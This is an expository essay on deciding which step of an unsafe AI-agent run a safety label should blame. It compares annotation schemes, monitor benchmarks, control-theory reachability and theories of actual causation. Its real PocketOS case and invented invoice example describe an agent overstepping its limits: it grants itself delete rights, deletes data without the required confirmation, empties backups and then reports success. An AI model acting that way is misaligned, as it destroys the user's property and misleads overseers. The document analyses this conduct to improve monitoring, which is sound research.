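# Assigning blame to the right moment when people label an agent's behaviour unsafe

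## Unsafe labels, sequences of actions and the question of when

Automated systems now do a lot of work that takes many actions. A program that tidies a company's files, or a car that drives itself, acts, registers what happened and acts again, often dozens or hundreds of times before it finishes. When such a sequence ends in harm, somebody may go through the record and label the behaviour unsafe. Developers then use the label to train the system not to repeat the behaviour, or to train a monitor that will stop it next time. For either purpose, they need to know which moment the label refers to. People who label the whole sequence without naming a moment leave that choice to whatever method processes the label afterwards.

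The question of which moment to blame is older than artificial intelligence. Philosophers ask which of several events caused an outcome, courts ask which causes make somebody liable, and psychologists measure how people divide blame among the events in a chain.

### Agents, runs and steps

An *agent* is a system that works on a task by choosing one action after another, seeing some of the result of each action before choosing the next. Many current agents consist of a language model (a program that produces text) and a set of tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the model uses the output to write its next command. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitors for such agents, uses definitions that also fit most other agents. At each step the agent proposes an action, and after the action has executed, the agent receives an observation, such as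 a list of files or an error message. The *run* consists of the user's request, the available tools and the whole series of actions and observations. Many papers call this a "trajectory". A *step* is one action within the run, and a *prefix* is the part of the run up to a given step.

Runs differ a lot in length. The 357 runs in *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of when agents cross into unsafe behaviour, had between 2 and 25 steps, with a mean of 8.3. The 596 runs in *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) had an average of 24 steps. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses simulated robots, and some of its runs last a thousand steps. These counts depend partly on what the person building the record chooses to treat as one step. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats every token, roughly a word or a piece of one, as a separate action.

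A step can look harmless by itself and still be part of something harmful. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, give the example of an agent that creates an empty script and changes its permissions. These steps turn out to be part of the harm if later steps write a harmful program into the script or set it to run automatically. So an annotator cannot always judge an action without seeing the steps before it, and sometimes needs to see the rest of the run as well.

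### What an annotator can mark

An *annotator* is whoever applies the label, often a person. It can also be another language model, called a *model annotator*, and a lot of current data is labelled by a mixture of methods. In *SafetyDrift*, fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps and a model annotator labelled the rest. For *DreamGuard* (2026), a language model proposed labels wherever the original data had no reliable ones, and two people then reviewed the proposals independently. In most of their experiments, Low and colleagues used no annotator. Instead, a simulator computed the verdicts from a cost that the learning system had no access to.

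The coarsest label is a single verdict on whether the whole run was acceptable. It is easy to give, because the annotator only has to see whether something went wrong. Annotators can also judge a prefix of the run, deciding whether it has gone wrong by a given checkpoint. Low and colleagues treat the verdict on a whole run as the special case in which the only checkpoint is the end. A third option is to compare segments of runs. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses pairs of segments with the safer one marked, which doesn't show how much safer it is.

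Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show the annotator the entire run, divide it into segments of equal length, and ask for a label on each. A segment counts as unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. They considered asking people to count the unsafe states or use their own judgement, but rejected both because they expected less consistent answers. Shorter segments locate unsafe behaviour more precisely but require more labels.

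The most detailed labels apply to single steps. Zheng and colleagues label every action in their training data "safe" or "unsafe". Wang and colleagues label one or more risky steps in each unsafe run. *DreamGuard* allows exactly one, the earliest proposed action whose execution would cause a concrete hazard. If reviewers cannot settle on such a step from the record, the run keeps its overall verdict but is excluded from the timing measurements. This precaution is sensible, but it also implies that some runs have no step everyone can agree on.

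Some labels cover an interval, which is longer than a single step but shorter than the whole run. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model annotator mark the stretch of steps during which an intervention would be warranted. They criticise earlier data for identifying the unsafe run or the unsafe step, but not the point at which the risk first becomes visible or the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. A person can also provide a label by taking control from the agent during the run, and the moment of this *takeover* serves as the label.

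### Constraints, costs and what the labels have to supply

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, researchers usually express safety as a *constraint*, a rule about which states or actions the agent must avoid. The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number attached to each step that measures progress on the task. The constrained version adds a second number to each step, the *cost*, and a budget *b*. The agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, should then solve

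$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b .$$

Here *s* and *a* are the state and the action at step *t*, *R* is the reward and *C* the cost. In words: collect as much reward as possible on average, while the average total cost of a run stays at or below *b*. (Many papers also shrink the later terms by a discount factor, which changes nothing here.)

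*Certified Safety Curation* calls a run unsafe when its summed cost exceeds the budget, but calls a policy safe when its *expected* cost stays within the budget, so a safe policy can still produce unsafe runs. Low and colleagues use a budget of 25 in their main experiments. Under that budget, a policy that produces a cost of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth counts as safe because its expected cost is 10, even though one run in ten is far over the budget.

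All of this requires somebody to write down *C*, and often nobody can. Low and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that leaves its lane. The time it spends outside the lane is easy to measure but hard to turn into a cost, because the same swerve may be fine at low speed around a pothole and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. Chirra and colleagues add that the cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and every other kind of bad driving while accounting for all the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, and that people disagree about what is safe. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), experts in many settings cannot formulate their constraints at all, because the constraints are part of their expertise rather than something they could recite.

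The same people can still label a drive acceptable or unacceptable. The hope is to recover the cost function from these labels, which means working out a number for every step even when the annotator has judged only the drive as a whole.

### Why a verdict on the run leaves the timing open

Low and colleagues give an example of a run that is acceptable up to step 20 and in violation by step 40. These two verdicts narrow the first violation only to somewhere between steps 21 and 40. Even that relies on their openly stated assumption that a violation is irreversible, so no later action can put it right. Without this assumption, an acceptable verdict at step 20 would not rule out an earlier violation. An agent that exceeded its permissions at step 10 and handed them back at step 15 might pass an inspection at step 20.

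If violations are irreversible, an annotator can find the first violating step among the twenty with at most five more verdicts, by judging the prefix that ends at step 30, then one that ends halfway through whichever half remains, and so on. But the step at which the total cost exceeds the budget need not be the step to blame. Suppose every step from 10 onwards costs 1 and the budget is 25. The total is 11 after step 20 and 31 after step 40, so the two verdicts are the same as before, and the total first exceeds the budget at step 35. Step 35 added the same cost as step 10 and each of the 24 steps between them.

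Researchers use the term *credit assignment* for the general problem of dividing responsibility for an outcome among the steps that preceded it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the idea from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described it as distributing the credit for a success among the many decisions involved. Assigning blame for a failure is the same problem applied to a bad outcome. The survey found little discussion of how to define "credit" mathematically. Most methods use a proxy, typically the reward an agent can expect after taking a given action, and it remains unclear what distinguishes credit from a general measure of an action's influence.

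*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes some widely used training methods that give every part of a run the same credit. This is crude but works well enough when the run is short. Language-model agents, however, take from 10 to more than 100 turns with a single reward at the end, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

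Reading the record more closely does not always help either, as Zhang proves with a simple construction. Suppose a hidden coin decides whether the agent takes action A or action B, and the agent succeeds every time. In one possible world, A would have worked whichever way the coin fell, but B would have failed whenever the coin selected A. In another world, the roles are reversed. A is better on average in the first world and worse in the second, yet the record of actions and outcomes is identical in both. Working out which action deserves the credit therefore requires some knowledge of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which the record may not contain.

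The difficulty also appears when the task is only to read a finished run and identify the risky steps. Wang and colleagues took artificially generated runs with planted mistakes and asked language models whether each run was unsafe, then which steps were risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 on the first task and 36.07 on the second, on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. The second score was low even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. The second task also required choosing the right one of twelve failure types, so timing does not explain the whole drop. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the distance between the step where a risk originates and the step where it becomes visible.

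### An example: the missing invoices

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to founder Jeremy Crane's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the company's cloud provider deleted both, and the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent's decision: the provider's interface required no confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens carried broad permissions. Most of those conditions were in place before the agent made the call.

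The following invented example resembles the PocketOS case but spreads the events over several steps, so that the moments someone might blame are separate. A company asks an agent to free disk space.

1. The agent lists the folders on the disk.
2. It reads an outdated note and concludes that the folder "archive", which holds the company's invoices, is unused.
3. It gives itself delete rights on that folder.
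4. It compresses old logs.
5. It deletes the folder without the confirmation that the company's rules require. A backup copy remains.
6. It empties the backup store, so the loss is permanent.
7. It reports success.

Next morning staff find the invoices missing.

Almost every annotator would readily reject this run. If they judge the run as a whole and a training method spreads that judgement evenly across the steps, compressing the old logs at step 4 receives as much blame as the deletion at step 5, even though compressing logs is a good way to free disk space. Choosing a single step to blame is harder, and two careful annotators could choose different steps even if both read the record correctly.

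Existing data sets differ in this way, depending on their purpose. Luo and colleagues were building a detector that intervenes while the agent is working. In their malicious tasks, they marked as harmful only the steps that directly carry out an attack, because they wanted the detector to respond to the dangerous action rather than the intent behind the whole task. Wang and colleagues wanted to test auditors of finished runs, so they marked the steps where the agent's own failures occurred, regardless of where in the run the consequences appeared. Which of the seven steps should carry the label may therefore depend on what the label is for.

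## The moments a label could point to

In the missing-invoices run, at least six moments could be the one to blame. They depend on different facts, so an annotator who can identify one may be unable to identify another.

| Moment | Definition | In the example | What the annotator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The earliest mistake from which the harm developed | Step 2: the agent trusts an outdated note | What the agent believed, and whether its evidence supported that |
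| Signal | The first step at which an observer can see the risk from the prefix alone | Step 3: it gives itself delete rights | What an observer could tell at that point, without knowing the ending |
| Boundary | The first step that itself breaks a rule or becomes unsafe | Step 5: it deletes the folder without confirmation | The rules in force |
| Last preventable step | The latest step at which stopping the agent, before the action executes, still prevents the harm | Step 6: it empties the backup store | What somebody could still undo |
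| Point of no return | The step after which a given controller can no longer avoid the harm | Step 6 for the best possible controller, probably earlier for this agent | What somebody could still undo, and who is in control |
| Discovery | The moment at which somebody notices the harm | The next morning, after step 7 | Only the outcome |

### Origin

The origin is often a mistaken belief, and the action at that step, such as reading a note, can look harmless. To blame step 2, an annotator has to know that the note was outdated and that the later deletion relied on it. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators five questions for judgements of this kind, including whether the user authorised the action, whether the agent's factual judgement rests on evidence, and whether the agent is keeping correct track of the current state. Step 2 fails on evidence and step 5 on authorisation. Both would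 get a label under their guidelines, because annotators mark each distinct failure separately.

An agent can recover from its first mistake, so that mistake is not always the origin of a later failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) judges each step on its own, so a successful run can contain a mistake that a later step offset. *AgentRx* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failed runs, discusses a case from an existing data set, Who&When, in which the label was on step 3, where the agent could not open some documents. The agent recovered, so *AgentRx* rejects step 3 as the cause of the eventual failure.

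The Who&When labels are meant to mark the *decisive step*, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares these labels with its own failure origins in 88 runs, and counts a disagreement only when the origin comes after the decisive step. The two can differ because several steps can fit the definition of a decisive step. Correcting step 2, step 5 or step 6 would have saved the invoices, so the annotator needs an additional rule, such as "take the earliest", to pick one.

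The origin of a failure may not be a choice the agent made. Of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, only 40 began with a decision. In the example, someone let the note go out of date before the run started, and the agent cannot learn to prevent that. A label used to train the agent should probably go on the agent's first mistake, which was trusting the note.

### Signal

Once the agent has given itself delete rights at step 3, an observer who knows what the folder holds has a reason to intervene. An observer who also knew the note's age could have seen the risk one step earlier. The moment the annotator picks therefore depends on what they assume the observer knows. The annotator must also ignore how the run ended, which is hard after reading the ending.

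The moment a label points to also depends on how much evidence the label requires. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on foreseeing risks in long runs, used a model annotator to sort 75,180 prefixes into three categories. The annotator labelled 18,665 prefixes "unsafe", meaning that they gave sufficient evidence that harm would follow, and 22,415 "potential unsafe", meaning that they showed a real risk without explicit harmful intent. Anyone who has to name a single signal must decide whether a "potential unsafe" prefix is enough.

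Confusing the signal with the boundary can move a label by many steps. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) introduced MobileRisk, a collection of runs by agents that operate phones. Its guidelines tell annotators to find the first unsafe step in any run where a step violates the safety constraints, which sounds like the boundary. But according to *MobileGrail* (2026), the labels mark where a risk begins. In one run, the user asks the agent to clear the cache. The label is on step 7, where the agent selects "Show all items", but the agent does not confirm any removal until step 28. In another run, the label is on a step where the agent only waits for a second. *MobileGrail* considers such labels reasonable for marking where a risk begins, but too early for training a monitor to block actions.

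### Boundary, last preventable step and discovery

An annotator needs the rules to find the boundary. The company in the example requires confirmation before a deletion, so the boundary is step 5. If it also prohibited agents from extending their own permissions, the boundary would move to step 3, even though the agent's actions were the same.

The last preventable step depends on facts that may be missing from the record. Step 6 qualifies because the backup, the only remaining copy of the invoices, existed until then. If the storage provider kept deleted data for a month, somebody could still recover the invoices after step 6. The last preventable step also depends on which harm the annotator means. It is step 6 if the harm is permanent loss, but step 5 if the company counts a morning without its invoices as harm, because stopping the agent at step 6 would leave the folder empty until somebody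 restored it.

Discovery takes the least knowledge to identify, and it is the least informative of the six moments. If staff had looked for the invoices a month later, the discovery would have come a month later, even though the agent's run was the same.

### Schemes that record several moments

Gu and colleagues record three moments for every unsafe run in *StepSafe*: the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step. The moments must come in that order, but two or all three may fall on the same step. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled each run after reading all of it. A second model then checked each label using only the part of the run available at that step, which should catch some labels that rely on hindsight.

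The three moments determine what a monitor should do at each step. It should let the agent continue before the signal, ask for clarification at any step from the signal until just before the boundary, and stop the agent at any step from the boundary through the last preventable step. In the invoice example, the monitor should let the agent continue at steps 1 and 2, ask at steps 3 and 4, and stop it at steps 5 and 6. Step 4, the harmless compression of old logs, is labelled "ask" because a risk is already visible when the agent takes it. That label is sensible advice to a monitor, but it shouldn't be read as a judgement on compressing logs.

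The instructions define the boundary as the first action that executes, attempts or "materially enables" the harmful behaviour, among other things. An annotator could argue that granting delete rights materially enables the deletion, and move the boundary to step 3. The instructions also count an attempt at an irreversible operation as the harm step even if the attempt fails. This suits a monitor that has to judge an action before its outcome is known, but the recorded "harm" may never have happened.

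*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) records two moments in each of 1,139 simulated runs. A "round" is an action and the environment's response. The *first precursor round* is the earliest with a clear and specific sign of risk. The *trigger round* is the first in which the harm "is realized or becomes unavoidable". The window for intervention begins at the precursor and ends one round before the trigger. In the invoice example, the precursor would be step 3, the trigger step 6, and the window steps 3 to 5. *StepSafe*'s window also includes step 6, because its monitor judges an action before it executes, while the monitor in *PASTABench* judges a completed round.

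Models did this labelling too. GPT-4o labelled the runs first and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them independently, with an agreement of 0.756 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People then checked the results and agreed with 90.4% of them. These runs were easier to label than natural ones would be, because a language model had written them with instructions to begin normally, insert neutral warning signs and only then reach the dangerous operation. The rules also require the precursor to come strictly before the trigger, so a run in which the first sign of danger is the harmful command itself has no valid labels.

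Sun and colleagues tested sixteen language models, all since superseded, as monitors. GPT-4o did best, intervening inside the window and identifying the right type of risk in 40.74% of runs. The most common timing error was intervening too early, which the models did in 46.61% of runs on average. Without a labelled precursor round, many of those early interventions would have counted as successes because they came before the harm.

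The annotation rules in *AgentDoG2* (2026) distinguish between when a risk first enters the run, when the first substantive violation occurs, and when harm results. Annotators must not infer that a later moment occurred because an earlier one did. For example, if an attacker plants a malicious instruction and the agent checks it and refuses, the run contains a risk but is safe.

### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

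Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, has an exact definition of the point of no return. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish two sets of states. The *failure set* $\mathcal F$ contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and also the ones from which the failure is no longer avoidable, such as a car too close to the tree to stop. The tube is everything outside the safe set, which in a simpler notation than theirs is

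$$S_{\text{safe}}=\{\,s : \text{there is a } u \text{ such that, for every } w \text{ and every } t\ge 0,\ x(t; s,u,w) \text{ lies outside } \mathcal F\,\}.$$

Here *u* is a way of controlling the system, *w* is a way that disturbances such as wind and friction might behave, and *x*(*t*; *s*, *u*, *w*) is the state at time *t* after starting from *s*. A state is safe if some way of controlling the system keeps it out of the failure set however the disturbances behave.

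For example, a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall 100 metres away. Full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road and by 5 on a wet one. The road surface is the disturbance. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so this one needs 25 metres on the dry road and 40 metres on the wet one. If nobody brakes, the car enters the backward reachable tube after 3 seconds, when the wall is 40 metres away. After 3.75 seconds it can no longer stop even on a dry road. It enters the failure set after 5 seconds, when it hits the wall.

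The formula for the tube is weaker than Qadri and colleagues' description of it as the states from which failure is inevitable. Between 40 and 25 metres from the wall, the car is in the tube because no way of driving *guarantees* a stop, but it would still stop in time on a dry road. The tube depends on the car as well as the wall, so better brakes would shrink it. Their main theorem is about which of the two sets a learning method recovers from safe demonstrations, and it matters later for what labels teach.

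The definition assumes the best possible controller. A driver who needs a second to react travels another 20 metres before braking, and so must notice the wall from at least 60 metres away to be sure of stopping on a wet road. The car reaches that point 2 seconds into the drive, one second before it enters the tube. For a driver who has fallen asleep, the crash may be practically certain from the start.

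The same distinction applies to the invoices. After step 5, a perfect controller would notice the mistake and restore the folder from the backup. This agent probably won't, because it still believes the folder is unused. If asked when the loss became unavoidable, an annotator thinking of the perfect controller could answer step 6, while one thinking of this agent could answer step 5 or even step 2. Whether this agent would recover is a matter of probability, which researchers can estimate by restarting it many times from a given prefix. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents based on manual annotation, calls an error "unrecoverable" when its investigators did not observe the agent recovering, and states that this does not show recovery to be impossible.

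### The driving rule

Engineers of self-driving cars also have to decide when blame for a crash arises. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a crash between two cars, the first version defines the *Blame Time* as the first time before the crash at which one car was in the other's path and the distance between them was unsafe. A distance is safe if the rear car, after its response time, could still avoid a collision if the front car braked as hard as the rules assume possible. Blame depends on the situation at the Blame Time. If one car had just cut into the other's path, both are to blame unless one was clearly keeping to its lane. Otherwise, the rear car is to blame.

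The formal definition of the Blame Time does not support the paper's intuitive description of it as the "point of no return", after which nothing could prevent the accident. Suppose two cars with equally good brakes drive at 20 metres per second, and the rear car needs one second to respond, during which it holds its speed. The safe distance is then 20 metres. The rear car closes to 15 metres at noon and stays there for half a minute, until the front car brakes hard and they collide. The Blame Time is noon, but the rear driver could have prevented the crash by dropping back during the next half minute.

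In a later version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this moment the "Danger Threshold time" and define it as the start of the unbroken dangerous period leading up to the crash. They also specify how each car must respond after it, and prove that no collision occurs on a multi-lane road if every car complies, so the threshold is not a point of no return. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), which puts the rule into formal logic, holds a car responsible if it departed from the required policy at any time between the blame time and the crash. It adds that delays can give the two cars different blame times, and that it is not obvious that every accident has one.

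The rule therefore dates a crash to the moment a safety margin is lost. For the invoices, the nearest equivalent is step 5, which leaves the company with only one copy. After that step, a fault in the backup store would have destroyed the invoices even if the agent had stopped.

### Harm by accumulation and harm by omission

All these definitions work best when one step stands out. An agent might answer a stranger's questions about a hospital patient one detail per message, giving the town, the year of birth, the profession and so on. No single detail identifies the patient, but after the eighth message the stranger can work out who it is. The eighth message is both the boundary and the last preventable step, but its content is no worse than that of the other seven. If the agent had sent the same details in a different order, another detail would have come eighth and been labelled unsafe.

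The reachability definition still applies here if the "state" includes everything the agent has already disclosed. A monitor can use it to decide when to stop the agent, but it gives no reason to blame the final message more than the rest. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* calls a run that fails with no single decisive mistake a "diffuse failure" and excludes such runs from its analyses of first mistakes. *DreamGuard* gives its monitor a separate response for accumulated risk, a "hold" that interrupts the agent without declaring the current action hazardous. An annotator could similarly label the whole stretch of messages, which would be more accurate than putting all the blame on the last one.

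Omissions are harder still. Suppose an agent that looks after a server has to renew a security certificate by midnight on Friday. It spends the evening on other useful jobs, the certificate expires, and customers can no longer connect. No step breaks a rule, and stopping the agent at any of them would still have left the certificate unrenewed, so by the definition above there is no last preventable step. If renewal takes ten minutes, the backward reachable tube begins at 23:50, and the label would fall on whatever the agent was doing then. The car heading for the wall is similar, since the driver's only fault is failing to brake.

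*PASTABench* includes 27 runs in which the agent leaves out a required safety check. Together with 16 runs in which it bypasses a safety interlock, they form the category that the tested monitors handled worst. The monitors intervened in time and named the right type of risk in 0.0% to 32.6% of these runs, depending on the model. In one example, the agent tries to link a bank card without entering the verification code the system has requested. This omission is easier to date than the one in the certificate example because the agent skips the check while doing something else. Annotators can label that action, just as they can label step 5 for the missing confirmation in the invoices example. When there is no such action, they can still give an interval, from when the agent should have started to when it was too late. The schemes of Gu and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues both require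 particular steps or rounds, so their annotators would have to choose one anyway or discard the run.

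## Counterfactual tests and theories of actual causation

To find out which step caused a harm, an annotator can apply the *but-for test*, under which a step is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) finds a version of this idea in David Hume in 1748, but the best-known theory built on it is David Lewis's, from 1973. Such theories are about *actual causation*, which holds between particular events, such as one deletion and one loss. General claims such as "smoking causes cancer" need a different treatment.

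### The but-for test on the missing invoices

The test removes one step, keeps everything that doesn't depend on it the same, and lets later events change as a result. If an annotator instead removed the agent's false belief at step 2 but kept the deletion at step 5, the folder would still be gone and the belief would look irrelevant. The example assumes that the agent acts on its beliefs and does not retry failed commands, and that the harm is the permanent loss of the invoices.

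- Without step 2, the agent does not think the folder is unused and leaves both copies alone.
- Without step 3, the agent has no delete rights, so the deletion fails.
- Without step 4, the old logs stay uncompressed and the invoices are lost just the same.
- Without step 5, the folder survives, although its backup does not.
- Without step 6, somebody can restore the folder from the backup.

Steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 pass and step 4 fails. Step 7 also fails, because the loss is complete before the agent reports success. Step 1 passes if listing the folders was the agent's only way to find "archive". The test therefore distinguishes the steps that caused the loss from those that didn't, but it gives an annotator no basis for choosing among the causes.

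The result also depends on what replaces the step. "Without step 5" could mean that the agent leaves the folder alone, or that it asks for confirmation first. Suppose the manager had read the same outdated note and would have said yes. Then deleting the folder *rather than leaving it alone* caused the loss, but deleting it without asking *rather than after asking* did not. Some philosophers treat causation itself as relative to such a contrast. In the encyclopedia's example, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving without it made her ill, but stealing it rather than buying it made no difference.

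So a step can break a rule and cause the harm even though breaking the rule was not what caused it. For this reason, *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for assigning responsibility after incidents involving several agents, reports breach and causation separately. It can report that an agent breached a duty but that the breach did not change the outcome.

### The decisive error

The most direct attempt to turn a counterfactual test into a labelling rule comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who built the Who&When data set of failed runs. They start with a mistake at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps unchanged, and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". If the failed run now succeeds, the mistake is a *decisive error*. Several mistakes may qualify, so they choose the earliest:

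$$t^*=\min\{\,t : a_t \text{ is a mistake},\ Z(\tau)=1,\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the original run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step *t* and everything after it corrected, and *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. (Their systems contain several agents, so the full definition also names the agent that acted at step *t*.)

Correcting the later actions as well has a large effect on the result. If the agent makes a mistake while a perfect agent could still succeed, then correcting it and making every later action correct leads to success, by definition. Every mistake up to and including the one that makes failure unavoidable, even for a perfect agent, is therefore decisive, and no later mistake is. Taking the earliest decisive mistake then selects the first mistake in the run, unless the task was already hopeless when the agent made it.

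For the invoices, this definition picks out step 2, which seems reasonable. But suppose that at step 1 the agent also mistyped a folder name, got an error message and retyped the name correctly. If the typing error and all later actions are corrected, the invoices survive. The typing error therefore counts as decisive, and it gets the label because it comes first. Under the but-for test it is harmless, since the agent would have trusted the outdated note anyway. Step 4, where the agent compressed the logs, also satisfies the counterfactual part of the definition. If the agent had taken some other harmless action there, the corrections at steps 5 and 6 would have saved the invoices. Step 4 is excluded only because the definition requires the step to be a mistake.

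This may explain the disputed Who&When label on an agent that failed to open some documents and then recovered. If the failed attempt counts as a mistake, it is decisive under the formula, however little it contributed to the task's failure. But the annotators may not have followed the formula, because Zhang and colleagues also describe them as selecting the most severe mistakes, which is a different rule.

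Other methods select different causes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, lets the same fallible agent continue after the changed step and blames the *latest* step at which deciding again can still prevent the failure. That would be step 6 if the agent sometimes left the backup store alone when given the choice again. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a score of 1 to every step for which any proposed replacement turns the failure into a success. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) traces an error back to a step whose own error no earlier step explains, and discards errors that the agent later corrected. This rules out the typing error and leads to step 2, and possibly also to step 5, since a false belief about the folder does not explain why the agent skipped the confirmation.

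People can thus identify step 2, step 6 or four steps at once as the cause in the same run, although nobody disputes what depended on what. Engineers can use the earliest cause to correct the agent's reasoning, and the latest to place a last check before irreversible actions.

### When the harm was coming anyway

The but-for test is known to miss a cause when something else would have produced the same harm anyway. Suppose the agent finished at four in the afternoon, and somebody had scheduled a script to delete the folder and its backups at midnight. Staff would have found the invoices missing the next morning whatever the agent did, so no step passes the test. Yet the agent destroyed the invoices, and nothing was left to delete when the script ran.

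Philosophers call this *preemption*. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood a moment later. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, but hardly anyone doubts that her throw was the cause.

One reply is to describe the harm more narrowly. A loss at four o'clock is a different event from a loss at midnight, and the earlier one would not have happened without the agent. Lewis rejected this reply because it produces too many causes. If compressing the logs in step 4 delayed the deletion by two minutes, then without that step the loss would have come at 3:58, so step 4 would count as a cause of the loss at four o'clock.

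Under Lewis's own theory of 1973, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. This works if, for example, the script cancels itself as soon as another program takes delete rights on the folder. The loss doesn't depend on step 3, because without step 3 the script would have run. But once the script is cancelled, the loss depends on the deletion at step 5, and the deletion depends on step 3, so there is a chain from step 3 to the loss. The midnight script, however, remains ready until the loss is complete, so the loss depends on nothing the agent does along the way, and there is no such chain.

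### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed a definition that handles the midnight script. It exists in three versions, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) calls it the most influential definition of its kind, judging by citations. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the latest and simplest version. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine how some variables depend on others. An event *X* = *x* is then an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

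1. Both the event and the outcome happened.
2. There is some other value *x*′, and some set *W* of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have happened if *X* had been *x*′ while the variables in *W* kept their actual values.
3. *X* contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions.

If *W* is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any individual event that passes that test is still a cause. The definition extends the test by allowing other variables to be held fixed, but only at their actual values.

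For the invoices, let *D* = 1 if the agent deletes the folder, *B* = 1 if it empties the backup store, *S* = 1 if the script is scheduled, *M* = 1 if the script destroys a surviving copy at midnight, and *L* = 1 if the invoices are gone by morning. The equations are

$$M = S \wedge \neg(D\wedge B),\qquad L=(D\wedge B)\vee M .$$

In words, the script destroys something only if it is scheduled and the agent has left a copy. The invoices are gone if either the agent or the script has destroyed whatever copies existed. In reality *D*, *B* and *S* are all 1, so *M* is 0 and *L* is 1.

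If we set *D* to 0, so that the agent does not delete the folder, a copy survives until midnight. The script then destroys it, *M* becomes 1 and the invoices are still lost, which is why the but-for test fails. If we also freeze *M* at its actual value of 0, the script destroys nothing and *L* is 0. The deletion is therefore a cause, and the same calculation shows that emptying the backup store is one too. The script is not a cause, because *D* and *B* are still 1 when *S* is set to 0, so the invoices are lost whichever variables we freeze.

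The answer depends on including *M*. Without it, the natural equation is *L* = (*D* ∧ *B*) ∨ *S*, in which the agent and the script have similar roles. The deletion and the script are then each only part of a joint cause. Halpern and Pearl accept this dependence in *Causes and Explanations*. They hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a model, and that people who disagree about causes should argue about which model represents the situation better. An annotator therefore needs a record that shows whether the script actually deleted anything, not just a schedule.

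A second objection is that the frozen situation is strange, because the script is scheduled and a copy of the invoices exists, yet the script does not touch the copy. The definition uses this situation only to isolate what the agent did, but someone who finds it too artificial may not accept the result.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed another answer to the same problem, the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the test with the structural definition.

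The deletion at step 5, the emptying of the backup store at step 6, and the absence of a third copy form a set that is sufficient for the loss. Without the deletion, the other two would not be sufficient, so the deletion is a cause. The emptying of the backup store is a cause for the same reason. The script is outside this set and does not affect this result. It could complete a sufficient set only if a copy still existed at midnight, and none did.

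This reasoning works only if "sufficient" means that the conditions complete a process that produces the harm. In a looser sense, scheduling the script was sufficient by itself, because it guaranteed that the invoices would be gone by morning. To deal with this, before calculating any counterfactuals, Du and Chen discard each command whose effect did not actually reach the outcome. They prove that, with this step, their method agrees with the NESS test on a class of models they call monotone, which includes all their scenarios.

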